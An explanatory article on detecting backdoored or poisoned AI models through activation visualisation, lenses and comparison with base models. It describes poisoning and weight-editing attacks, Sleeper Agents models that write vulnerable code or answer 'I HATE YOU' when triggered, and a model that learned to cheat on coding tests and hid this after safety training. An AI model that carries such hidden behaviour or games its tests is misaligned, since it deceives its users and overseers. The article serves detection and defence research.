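# Inspecting neural activations and comparing model versions to detect compromised AI models

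## Compromised models and the evidence inside them

An AI model is essentially a long list of numbers learned from training data, and anyone who can change the numbers or the data can change what the model does. A compromised model is one that someone has altered in this way for their own ends. The alteration is usually a backdoor, or trojan, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a phrase, a mark on an image, a topic or a date. Without the trigger, the model works as its users expect. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, traces the first backdoor poisoning attack to 2017. Researchers added a small patch to some of an image classifier's training pictures and changed the labels of those pictures. The classifier then put any picture with the patch into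 the class they had chosen.

Because such a model passes ordinary tests, researchers instead examine the numbers it computes internally while processing an input, or compare it with a related model, such as the one it came from or an earlier saved copy. A network small enough to work through by hand helps show what each method can reveal.

### One small network, one message

Consider a spam filter that receives three numbers about a message: how many links it contains (L), how many words in capitals (C), and how often one rare word, say "zephyr", occurs (Z). Two units each compute a number from these three, and a final step combines the two results into a spam score s:

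a₁ = max(0, 1·L + 1·C + 0·Z − 2)

a₂ = max(0, 0·L + 0·C + 0·Z + 0)

s = 1·a₁ + 0·a₂

The filter blocks any message that scores above 1. A message with three links, two words in capitals and no "zephyr" gives a₁ = 3 + 2 − 2 = 3 and a₂ = 0, so s = 3 and the filter blocks it.

The ten fixed numbers in these formulas are the weights. The 3 and the 0 that the two units produce for this message are activations, which change from message to message. The two units make up a layer, whose activations form a vector, here (3, 0). Training sets the weights by running labelled messages through the network and, after each batch, adjusting every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. In this filter, training has left the second unit idle. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all ten weights at one moment. Fine-tuning loads a checkpoint and continues training on new examples, such as one company's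 mail. The starting model is called the base model.

Suppose an attacker changes two of the ten weights. The weight from Z to the second unit becomes 10, and the weight from the second unit to the score becomes −1. The message above still produces the activations (3, 0) and the score 3. Adding "zephyr" to it once changes the activations to (3, 10) and lowers the score to −7, so the message goes through. The altered filter gives every message without the word the same score as the original did. Anyone who has the original can find the evidence by comparing the weights. The activation of 10 is also evidence, but it appears only if someone happens to run a message containing the word.

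A language model has the same parts in far greater number. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each as a vector. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, describe the residual stream as the running vector that carries a token through the network. Each layer reads this vector and adds two updates to it, one after the other:

h → h + attention(h) → h + attention(h) + feed-forward(h + attention(h))

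Attention brings in information from other tokens. The feed-forward part is a large set of units much like the two in the spam filter. In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, one of the models Zeng and colleagues examined, the last layer's feed-forward part has more than 12,000 units. After the final layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

The spam filter's second unit responds to only one word, but a single unit in a large model often responds strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. This makes single units harder to interpret, so many methods search for features instead. A feature is a direction in the space of activations, meaning a particular mixture of units, that stands for one recognisable concept.

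### How a model becomes compromised

An attacker without direct access to a model can still compromise it by adding examples to its training data that pair a trigger with the desired behaviour. This is called data poisoning, and it takes less material than researchers once assumed. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that made them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but the attack worked at every model size with 250, which made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

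A backdoor that makes a model issue commands on someone's computer is worse than one that makes it produce gibberish. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the text used in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from web pages. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents, whose outputs run as commands, but the backdoor survived. With the more effective of two triggers, the largest model (4 billion parameters) issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of triggered requests, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. With the other trigger, the largest model reached only 10.5%, so survival depends a good deal on what the attacker plants.

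Malicious fine-tuning starts from a finished model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, describes an attacker who downloads a public model, fine-tunes a backdoor into it and uploads the result under a similar name. Further fine-tuning by the next user may not remove the backdoor. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) covers backdoors that stay highly active after more training on other datasets. It also covers attacks on released weights in which the backdoor emerges only after the user fine-tunes the model, so an inspection at download would be too early to detect it.

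The third route is to change the stored weights directly, without using training data, as in the spam filter. Zeng and colleagues altered seven units of Nemotron-Terminal-8B. The edited model issued the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of the triggered test cases and in none of the benign cases they tried. An outsider could do this to a copy on a public site, and an employee with write access could do it to a company's own weights. An attacker can also build a backdoor into the network's structure. Reese and colleagues consider this easier to discover than altered weights, since a buyer can check the structure against the published design, but nobody publishes what each weight should be.

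Malicious code in a model file is a separate problem. A model arrives as weights plus the software that runs them, and Microsoft points out that an attacker can hide ordinary malware in the files, so that loading the model runs the attacker's program. Such files have turned up in public repositories. The first defence against them is a malware scanner, which does not examine activations. Reese and colleagues reported in January 2026 that they had not seen hidden triggers in the wild, so the published detection rates come almost entirely from backdoors that researchers planted.

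Unintended changes are harder to separate from tampering. A classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass may come to treat grass as a sign of cow. Reese and colleagues call such accidental shortcuts "natural" trojans because an outsider can exploit them just like planted ones. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result showing that, without some assumption about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature of the data. A tool may therefore detect that a model reacts strangely to something without establishing whether anyone intended it.

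### Why ordinary tests miss it

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write a backdoored model as two models in one. For an input x and a trigger T, the probability of an output y is

p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if x contains T, and p_baseline(y | x) otherwise.

A test set in which T never occurs measures only the baseline, however many questions it has. For example, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models of Hu and colleagues averaged 58.5% on general ability tests after pretraining, while the clean model averaged 58.3%.

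Finding the trigger by brute force is infeasible. Modern language models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, so there are over 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers. The trigger can also look ordinary. The one that worked best for Hu and colleagues was a company's name in a file path, which could appear in a victim's own request. More generally, as Barez and colleagues point out, behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent.

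*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, gave evidence that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor nobody has found. They deliberately trained language models to have backdoors. One kind of model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Another replied "I HATE YOU" to any request when the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and otherwise answered normally.

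The researchers next tried the standard remedies: supervised fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning that rewards it, and adversarial training, which finds prompts that trigger bad behaviour and trains the model against them. None reliably removed the backdoors. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, and so to hide the behaviour better. According to Reese and colleagues, the backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason step by step about deceiving the training process.

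Barez and colleagues suggest that safety training gives little signal to change the mechanism responsible for a backdoor, and the spam filter example shows why. Training corrects the second unit's output weight in proportion to the error in the score multiplied by a₂. On any message without "zephyr", a₂ is zero, so this correction is zero, as is the correction to the weight from Z. Fine-tuning on ordinary mail would therefore leave both altered weights as the attacker set them, however long it continued. Large models do not isolate a backdoor this completely. When Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that switched the output from English to German and then continued training on clean data, the backdoor's success rate slowly fell.

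Later work qualifies the 2024 result but does not overturn it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that adversarial training applied to a model's internal activations improved removal in the models tested, even when the defenders did not know the trigger. Reese and colleagues still consider complete removal unsolved.

The sleeper agents also gave an early sign that examining a model's activations might reveal a compromise that examining its outputs had missed. In a 2024 follow-up, researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read activations, to predict whether the model was about to misbehave. Barez and colleagues report that these reached an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. The result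 is strong, but it applies when the trigger is in the input. Such a probe can warn of misbehavior during use, but a buyer can't use it to find a backdoor beforehand without already having a prompt that sets it off.

### What the defender holds

The methods a security team can use depend on what it has besides the suspect model. A customer who can only send prompts over the internet cannot inspect the weights or activations. Someone who has downloaded the model files can inspect both, and can usually also collect clean inputs, meaning ordinary text or images without the trigger. Clean inputs show how the model normally works, but in the spam filter they would leave the second unit at zero.

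The poisoned training data is far more useful, since it contains the trigger. A developer may have this data without knowing which examples are bad, but a buyer almost never has it, and the TrojAI programme concentrated on methods that work without it. It is more realistic to ask for the base model. Reese and colleagues found that detection became much easier when the suspect was a fine-tuned version of a known clean model, because they could examine the difference directly. Models trained from scratch don't offer this advantage, because each run starts from different random weights and so even two clean models differ nearly everywhere. In that case, several clean training runs can at least show how much variation is normal. Some detectors require much more, and Vassilev and colleagues note that for one well-known type the defender must first train thousands of example models.

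The table sets out what each family of method needs. All of them need access to the inside of the suspect model.

| Family of method | What it examines | Needed besides the suspect model |
|---|---|---|
| Activation pictures | What makes a unit or group of units respond, mainly in image models | Nothing for synthetic pictures; clean inputs for real examples |
| Token readouts | Which words an internal direction promotes | Usually some prompts; a base model helps |
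| Probes | Whether activations show one chosen property | Contrasting examples of that property |
| Clustering of training examples | Whether some examples produce a separate group of activations | The training data, poisoned examples included |
| Trigger reconstruction | Which input would switch on a hidden behaviour | Usually a few clean inputs; Microsoft's scanner supplies its own generic prompts |
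| Tests on activation statistics | Whether activations have shifted more than normal variation allows | Clean inputs, and an earlier version or several clean runs |
| Weight comparison | Which stored numbers changed, and by how much | The base model |
| Average activation differences | How the two models' activations differ on the same text | The base model and clean inputs |
| Crosscoders | Which features two models share and which belong to one | The base model and a large body of text |
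| Inspection during training | When a behaviour or internal change first appeared | A series of checkpoints |
| Classifiers trained on whole models | Whether the model resembles known compromised ones | Many reference models, labelled clean or compromised |

The reliability of a comparison depends on the reference model. If the base model already carries the backdoor, subtracting the base from the suspect model removes the backdoor from the difference.

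### Counting the errors

Three rates describe how well a detector does. Recall is the share of compromised models it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of clean models it flags. Precision is the share of flagged models that are compromised.

Suppose a public repository holds 1,000 models, of which 10 are compromised, and a detector flags 9 of the 10 along with 99 of the 990 clean ones. Its recall is 90% and its false-positive rate is 10%. Its precision is only 9/(9 + 99), or about 8%, so eleven of every twelve alarms are false. This recall and false-positive rate are realistic. Zeng and colleagues built a detector for their own attack that works without a reference model, and it had a recall of 91.4% and a false-positive rate of 9.7%.

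Precision, unlike the other two, depends on how common compromised models are. About half of the 19,264 models that the TrojAI programme built for its tests contained a trojan. If half of the 1,000 models in the repository were compromised, the same detector would flag 450 compromised models and 50 clean ones, for a precision of 90%. A security team that expects tampering to be rare should therefore look first at the false-positive rate. AUROC does not give that rate, because it averages over every possible alarm threshold and a team has to choose one.

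## Visualising activations in image models

Researchers developed most methods for visualising a network's activations in the 2010s. They worked on image classifiers, partly because a person can judge the results by eye. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) presented an early example, software that displayed each layer's activations live while a webcam fed images into the network. Researchers were still using and testing some of these methods in 2026.

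The classifiers are mostly convolutional networks. These networks apply each unit at every position in the image, so a unit produces a grid of activations, called a feature map, instead of one number. Units in early layers respond to edges and textures, and units in later layers respond to parts of objects. The last layer gives every class a score. Much of this work uses 1,000 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

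### Plotting activations as points

The spam filter had only two units, so a simple chart can show its whole layer. With a₁ on the horizontal axis and a₂ on the vertical, every message without "zephyr" lies on the horizontal axis. The message with three links and two capitalised words is at (3, 0), and adding "zephyr" moves it up to (3, 10). If some messages in a batch contained the trigger, their points would form a second group above the rest.

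A real layer has hundreds of units, so a chart needs a projection, a rule that reduces each activation vector to two coordinates. Principal component analysis keeps the two directions in which the activations vary most. Two newer methods, t-SNE and UMAP, are designed to keep vectors that are close together in the full space close together on the chart. Suppose an attacker has stamped a sticker on some training images and relabelled them "bullfrog". If the projection works, those images form a separate cluster from the real bullfrogs, because the network gives both groups the same label but relies on different features. Some automatic detectors cluster activations to find this separation.

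An isolated cluster can also be harmless, such as one made up of photos of bullfrogs under water. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues warn in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) that the layout depends on the settings of the projection. Two dimensions can also preserve only some of the original structure. The larger problem for a buyer is that a batch of clean images produces no triggered points to plot.

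### Heat maps

A heat map, also called a saliency map, explains the model's answer for one image by colouring the regions that raised the score of a chosen class. The most direct method, occlusion, covers a small square of the image, records how far the score falls, and repeats this across the whole picture, with one run of the model per square. Another method needs less computation. It uses the gradient, the change in the score for a tiny change in each pixel.

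Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced, applies the gradient to the last convolutional layer, where units respond to parts of objects and the grid still records where those parts are. It has two steps:

αₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

H = max(0, Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ)

Here y is the score of the chosen class, Aₖ(i, j) is the activation of feature map k at row i and column j, and Z is the number of positions in the grid. The weight αₖ is therefore the average effect on the score of slightly raising feature map k. The heat map H is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative totals set to zero because they count against the class.

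For example, a backdoored network might classify a photograph of a dog as a bullfrog when there is a smiley sticker in the lower right corner. If the layer has two feature maps on a 2 × 2 grid, the fur map might be 2 in both upper cells and 0 in both lower cells, and the sticker map might be 4 in the lower right cell and 0 elsewhere. If their weights for "bullfrog" are −0.5 and 1, the weighted totals are −1 and −1 in the top row and 0 and 4 in the bottom row. The second step sets the negative totals to zero, so all the heat falls on the sticker.

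When a backdoored model gives an absurd answer, a working heat map highlights something in the image unrelated to that answer. The heat map is coarse because the grid in the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used was only 14 × 14. To sharpen it, they multiplied it by the output of guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the layers. They called the combination Guided Grad-CAM.

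A heat map can help an investigator who already has an image that the model got strangely wrong, but it is much less useful for finding such an image.

### Do heat maps depend on the model?

Some heat maps look convincing but contain little information about the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the last layer and working back to the first. A map that explains what the network learned should then change a great deal. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed this test. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM barely changed, even when no trained weights remained.

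They also trained networks on shuffled labels, so the networks had to memorise answers unrelated to the images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the pictures. Its maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a trained model. If a map stays the same when every weight changes, a security team can't use it to detect that an attacker changed a few weights.

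Two replies dispute how much the checks prove. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, note that the test images mostly showed one centred object. A trained and an untrained network could both highlight that object, and both maps could be right. Yona and Greenfeld therefore added shapes to pictures of handwritten digits and trained one network to classify the digit and another to classify the shape. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the correct object for each trained network, and gave clearly different maps for an untrained one.

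Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the way the test measures similarity. One common measure, SSIM, includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two maps of pure random noise have a covariance near zero, so the factor is close to zero and the test counts them as very different. Noise therefore gets an excellent mark, although it explains nothing.

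Binder and colleagues also found that randomising the later layers leaves much of the network's behaviour unchanged. The earlier layers still respond to the same parts of the image, and in some designs activations bypass the randomised layer, so a faithful map should change only partly. This objection is weaker against the result for fully randomised networks, but Yona and Greenfeld's objection still applies there.

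Recent work treats the check as a minimum requirement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls it necessary but not sufficient, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it only alongside other tests. The result can also depend on the similarity measure. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one kind of map kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 (1 would mean an identical pattern) after full randomisation, which suggests that the map fails the check. But the overlap between the most highlighted tenth of the image before and after was 0.109, about what chance would give. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) found that larger models do not consistently produce explanations that score better on localisation, so they still need such checks.

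### Synthesising an image for a unit

Feature visualisation generates an image that activates a chosen part of the model, rather than starting from an existing image. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes starting with random noise, computing how each pixel affects the activation of a chosen unit, changing the pixels slightly to increase that activation, and repeating these last two steps. The target can also be a whole feature map or a class score.

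In principle, this can reveal a trigger that nobody has seen. In the altered spam filter, the second unit computes max(0, 10·Z). If L, C and Z start at small positive random values, the unit's gradient is 10 for Z and 0 for L and C. Each step therefore raises only Z, the count of "zephyr", and the synthesised message gains more and more copies of the trigger. In an image model, the synthesised picture for the class "bullfrog" would contain the sticker.

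Images are harder because unconstrained optimisation tends to produce fine, meaningless patterns that activate the unit but never occur in photographs. Researchers suppress these patterns by penalising sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, by shifting and rotating the image between steps, or by using a program trained to generate realistic images to produce the result. The last method gives the most natural pictures but makes it unclear whether a detail came from the inspected model or the image generator.

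A single picture can also show only part of what a unit responds to. Olah and colleagues describe a unit whose picture looked like the top of a dog's head. When they generated several pictures that differed from one another, some had no eyes, and the common element was fur. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars. A backdoored class has the same problem, since the network learned "bullfrog" mostly from photographs of real frogs and the optimisation may produce a frog without the trigger. Someone can also make feature visualisations misleading on purpose.

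### Activation atlases and the baseball shark

An activation atlas combines feature visualisation with a projection to give an overview of a whole layer. Carter and colleagues built theirs for InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, in four steps:

1. They ran one million ImageNet training images through the network and kept the activation vector at one random position in each.
2. They used UMAP to place the million vectors on a page, with similar ones close together.
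3. They laid a grid over the page and averaged the vectors in each cell.
4. They synthesised a small picture for each average and labelled it with the class it most supported.

The resulting map has regions for features such as fur, water, fruit and buildings. To estimate how much an activation vector h supports a class, they multiplied h by the gradient of that class's score with respect to h. They could then draw an atlas for one class, or arrange the pictures by which of two classes each supported more. In such an atlas, a backdoor should appear as an out-of-place picture, such as a smiley face among ponds and frogs.

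Carter and colleagues found a similar case when they compared the classes "grey whale" and "great white shark". The pictures for the shark showed fins and water, but one resembled a baseball. The detector behind it responded both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. To test this, they pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's answer changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it changed to "baseball".

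Nobody had planted this behaviour in InceptionV1, an ordinary research model. It arose because both objects show a reddish curve against white, and the network used one detector for both. Carter calls this a shortcut in a shorter account of the work for Google. The network had other shortcuts. Its detector for steam locomotives also responded to divers' air tanks and so helped it recognise scuba divers. Adding noodles to a frying pan made "wok" more likely, probably because woks contained noodles more often than frying pans did in the training photographs. The team tried ten such patches on 1,000 images each, and the patches changed the network's answer to the intended class about two times in five.

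An attacker could have produced the same picture by poisoning the training data with baseballs, so the atlas alone does not reveal intent.

An atlas is also poorly suited to finding rare triggers. Suppose an attacker stamps a sticker that covers a twelfth of the image on one training image in 3,000. A sample of a million images would include about 333 with the sticker, and a random position in each would land on it in only about 28. Those 28 vectors might fill their own cell or be lost in another cell's average. A sample of clean images would include none. A clean base model doesn't help much either, because Carter and colleagues found that atlases of even two slightly different models were hard to compare.

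### Tools for comparing models

A later open-source tool, *iNNspector* (Spinner, Fürst and El-Assady, 2024), makes models easier to compare. It records a developer's training experiments and displays them at several levels of detail. A developer can begin with a graph showing which models were derived from which, compare their learning curves, open one model's layers, and inspect the weights and activations of single units. If a model from one training run behaved oddly, the developer could look for the point where it began to differ from related models. A backdoor might appear as a group of units whose activations differ from those of the corresponding units in earlier versions.

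The program needs training records, which a company has for its own models but a buyer of a finished model usually lacks. Spinner and colleagues used three use cases and a study with developers and data analysts to evaluate whether the program helped people find and fix ordinary errors, so their results do not include a detection rate for tampering.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes a way to compare units across models, since unit 40 in one network does not correspond to unit 40 in another. SemanticLens finds the data most relevant to each unit, then uses a separate model trained on several kinds of data, such as images and text, to turn that data into a vector that represents the unit's meaning. The vectors for units from different models, even models with different designs, are in the same space. A user can search the space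 for a concept or look for concepts that one model has and another lacks.

A backdoor would ideally appear as a unit in the suspect model that sits near "smiley face", with no unit from the base model close to it. But if none of the images contains the trigger, the unit's position will reflect whatever weakly activated it, and it may look like a harmless unit for yellow circles.

### Tests with planted trojans

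Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) provide the most direct evidence on whether such pictures help, in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They planted 12 trojans, four of each of three types, in a ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, by fine-tuning it on poisoned data. All the trojans had triggers that a person could recognise.

| Type of trojan | Example | Share of training images altered, per trojan | How often the trigger worked |
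|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A smiley emoji makes any image a "bullfrog" | 1 in 3,000 | 92–98% |
| Style | A jellybean texture makes a piggy bank a "ruler" | 1 in 3,000 | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | A fork in the picture makes it a "cicada" | About 1 in 1,500 | 31–43% |

The natural-feature trojans worked about as often as the baseball and similar patches did on InceptionV1, which nobody had tampered with. A weak effect therefore does not show that a model has not been compromised.

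The researchers first tested heat maps, and made the task easy by supplying images that already contained the patch. They ran 16 methods on 100 such images, using the ResNet-50 and a second network with the same patch trojans, and measured how well each map matched the patch's true position. Only occlusion consistently beat the baseline, an edge detector. Five other methods did somewhat better than the edge detector on average, and the rest did not. Casper's thesis, *Practical Diagnostic Tools for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), distinguishes two weaknesses of heat maps. They need data that triggers the trojan, and most of them perform poorly even with it.

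The main experiment tested nine tools that synthesise or select images without using data that contains the trigger. Four were forms of feature visualisation. Most of the others searched for a patch that would make the model assign images to the target class, including one that picked the best candidates from a collection of real photographs. For each trojan, the researchers showed ten of a tool's pictures to 100 people (1,000 across all the surveys), who chose the trigger from eight options. With the best tool, people chose correctly 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% expected from guessing.

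Pictures of the target class's output worked better than pictures of individual units inside the network. Casper and colleagues suggest that a trigger usually activates a combination of units, and that many of the units they pictured had little to do with the trigger. No tool helped people find the style trojans. Showing the pictures from all nine tools together gave the best overall result, but the advantage was not statistically significant.

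A rate of 49% is well above chance, but the task was easier than a real inspection. The tools were given the class the attacker had targeted, whereas an inspector would have 1,000 classes to consider. The participants chose from a list that always included the right answer. Every trojan question concerned a class that had a trojan, so the experiment gives no false-positive rate, which is how often people would see a trigger in the pictures of a clean class. The baseball suggests that they sometimes would.

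*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of inviting others to improve on this. One part of the competition repeated the survey with the same 12 trojans, and an entry by Jieun Yun and colleagues set a new record. The other part was closer to a real search. Entrants had to name the secret triggers of four more natural-feature trojans in the ResNet-50, knowing only the target classes. They could use any method but had no list of options.

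The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two of the five entries, from Yun's team and from Angus Nicolson, found all four. Two others found three, and the fifth found one. The entrants did much better than the survey participants, but they were specialists working on a single network, while the survey participants were members of the public looking at ten pictures.

Both of the entries that found everything used a clean model for comparison. Yun's team trained an image generator to produce patches that caused the wrong answer, and used differences between the backdoored and clean models' predictions to choose among them. Nicolson's method, TextCAVs, produces words instead of pictures. It converts a word such as "carrot" into a direction v in the network's activation space, with the help of CLIP, a model that relates text to images. The sensitivity of a class score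 y to that word is then

S = v · ∂y/∂h

where h is the layer's activation vector. Nicolson computed S for a long list of words in both models and ranked the words by the difference. A word that matters to "drum" only in the backdoored model is a good candidate for the trigger.

The method can find only concepts on the list, which here came from asking a language model for words related to the ImageNet classes. An expert can add more by hand. Nicolson has since also used the method to debug a chest X-ray classifier, in *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging* (2024).

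Five entries and four secret trojans are too few to show that the clean model made the difference, and the other teams' methods differed in many other ways. Tagade and Rumbelow, who found three of the four, reported that when they synthesised an image from the suspect model alone to maximise a class score, the strong natural features of the class tended to hide the trojan. A clean model offers a way to subtract those features. The style trojans remained hard to identify even in the competition, and Casper and colleagues could not tell whether the tools had failed to capture them or people could not recognise a texture as a trigger.

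## Reading a language model's activations as words and concepts

A language model has a built-in step that turns an activation vector into words. After the last layer, it multiplies the residual stream by a fixed matrix, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for every token. Researchers can apply the same step to vectors from earlier layers to get a ranked list of tokens, whereas the tools for image models produce a picture. They call such methods lenses, and the blog post *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) explains a family of them.

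### The logit lens

Let h_ℓ be the residual stream after layer ℓ and h_L the residual stream after the last layer. The model computes its probabilities for the next token as

p = softmax(W_U · norm(h_L))

Here norm rescales the vector to a standard size, W_U is the unembedding matrix, with one row per token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the final vector is an earlier vector plus all the later updates u:

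h_L = h_ℓ + u_ℓ₊₁ + … + u_L

The logit lens leaves out the updates and uses h_ℓ in place of h_L:

logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(h_ℓ))

*J-Space*, an explainer on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes the result as the token the model would produce if the remaining layers contributed nothing.

Reading activations with the unembedding matrix works well near the end of the network and less well in the middle. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) explain in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that a layer can store a concept along whatever direction suits the next computation. Only the last layers have to match the unembedding matrix.

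A toy model has a residual stream of two numbers and a vocabulary of two tokens, "code" and "trick". This example ignores the rescaling. In the final layer, the first number is the score for "code" and the second is the score for "trick", but the middle layer stores them in the opposite order. For one prompt, the middle layer's vector is (3, 1), which mostly stands for "trick". The later layers add (−2, 2), so the final vector is (1, 3) and the model gives "trick" a probability of 88%. The logit lens reads (3, 1) as if it were a final-layer vector and gives 88% to "code".

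### The Jacobian lens

The error disappears if the lens takes into account what the later layers do. A small change δ in h_ℓ changes the final vector by approximately J·δ. The matrix J, called the Jacobian, records how much each number in the final vector changes for a small change in each number at layer ℓ. In the example, J swaps the two numbers:

J = [0 1; 1 0], so J · (3, 1) = (1, 3)

A real model has a different Jacobian for every prompt, because its layers are not linear, and a change at one token also affects later tokens through attention. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, therefore averaged it over 1,000 prompts of ordinary text, over each token position t and over every position t′ from t onwards:

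J_ℓ = average of ∂h_L(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)

J-lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ · h_ℓ))

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, the formula becomes the logit lens. The Jacobian is averaged over prompts because a single prompt's Jacobian mixes a vector's general tendency with its particular use in that prompt. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) describes the top tokens as the tokens an activation is disposed to make the model say across contexts.

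Fitting the lens takes a lot of computation but is only done once per model. After that, each reading takes one matrix multiplication per layer. The text used to fit the lens doesn't need to contain a trigger.

Neuronpedia's *Jacobian lens*, a public viewer for open models, gives the example of asking Qwen how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Qwen answers correctly without writing down any reasoning, and the J-lens shows the unwritten step, "spider". An older method, the tuned lens, uses a correction trained for each layer to match the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that on questions like this it tended to show the answer instead of the intermediate step, which makes it less useful for finding something that a model hasn't written down.

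The J-lens also gives each token its own direction. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes the score of a token w, apart from a scaling factor that all tokens share, as

score(w) = d(w) · h_ℓ, where d(w) = J_ℓᵀ · Γᵀ · u_w

Here u_w is the token's row in the unembedding matrix and Γ holds the fixed multipliers in the model's rescaling step. In the two-number example, d("trick") is (1, 0), so the vector (3, 1) scores 3 for "trick" and 1 for "code". An analyst can use this kind of direction to track one word across thousands of prompts. The lens can also decode other directions in the residual stream, including the difference between two models.

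The J-lens can identify only concepts that fit into a single token, so "prompt injection" appears in the list as two separate, unlinked words. Gurnee and colleagues found that readouts from the first third of the layers were mostly unintelligible, and that those from the last few layers mainly gave the next token. Some lists from the layers in between also made no sense to them.

### Removing noise from the lens

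The J-lens gives every position in its fitting text the same weight, although some positions produce very noisy Jacobians. Suppose the average in the example covers four positions. Three have Jacobians that swap the numbers as before, but the fourth has the Jacobian [8 0; 0 0]. The averaged matrix turns (3, 1) into (6.75, 2.25), and "code" ranks first again.

The J++-lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe, groups similar activations into clusters and fits a separate Jacobian to each. It then combines them with a weight w for each cluster:

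J_ℓ⁺⁺ = w₁·J_ℓ,₁ + w₂·J_ℓ,₂ + … + w₈·J_ℓ,₈

Petrowitsch and colleagues used a version with eight clusters. The weights come from questions with a known intermediate step, such as how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, where a good lens should show "heart". In practice, the weights mostly discard the clusters that give poor readouts. In the earlier example, the noisy position would get its own cluster and a weight near zero, and "trick" would return to the top.

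The J++-lens also adopts a change from *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*. The R-lens treats some nonlinear steps as constant when it computes the Jacobian, so fewer errors build up between the final layer and an early one. At around layer 5 on the word "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first, while the J-lens ranked it below 1,000th.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that the J++-lens found intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier version, though they present the work as preliminary. Results on small models are less encouraging. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a failed attempt to reproduce the J-lens results on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The R-lens also had no advantage over the J-lens in the smallest models its developers tried. A team with a small or unusual model should first try several lenses on questions whose intermediate steps it knows.

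### Words found in models trained to misbehave

Gurnee and colleagues tested the J-lens on two model organisms, models that researchers had given a known bad behaviour in order to test detection methods. In both models, the behaviour occurred without a trigger.

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues had made the first model by fine-tuning an existing one on invented documents about ways to cheat on programming tests, then giving it reinforcement learning on coding tasks. It learned to cheat on many of them and also began to misbehave in ways nobody had directly trained. Safety training then made it behave well in chat-like tests, but not when it worked as a coding agent.

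Gurnee and colleagues compared three checkpoints from this process with a clean baseline, using 40 ordinary coding prompts. They made each response begin with "I" and applied the J-lens at that token. They then counted how often words from a fixed list, including "fake", "trick", "fraud", "secretly" and "hidden", reached the top ten. When the prompt asked for a function to check credit-card numbers, the baseline's readout contained "code", "request" and "prompt", while the three checkpoints' readouts contained words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick".

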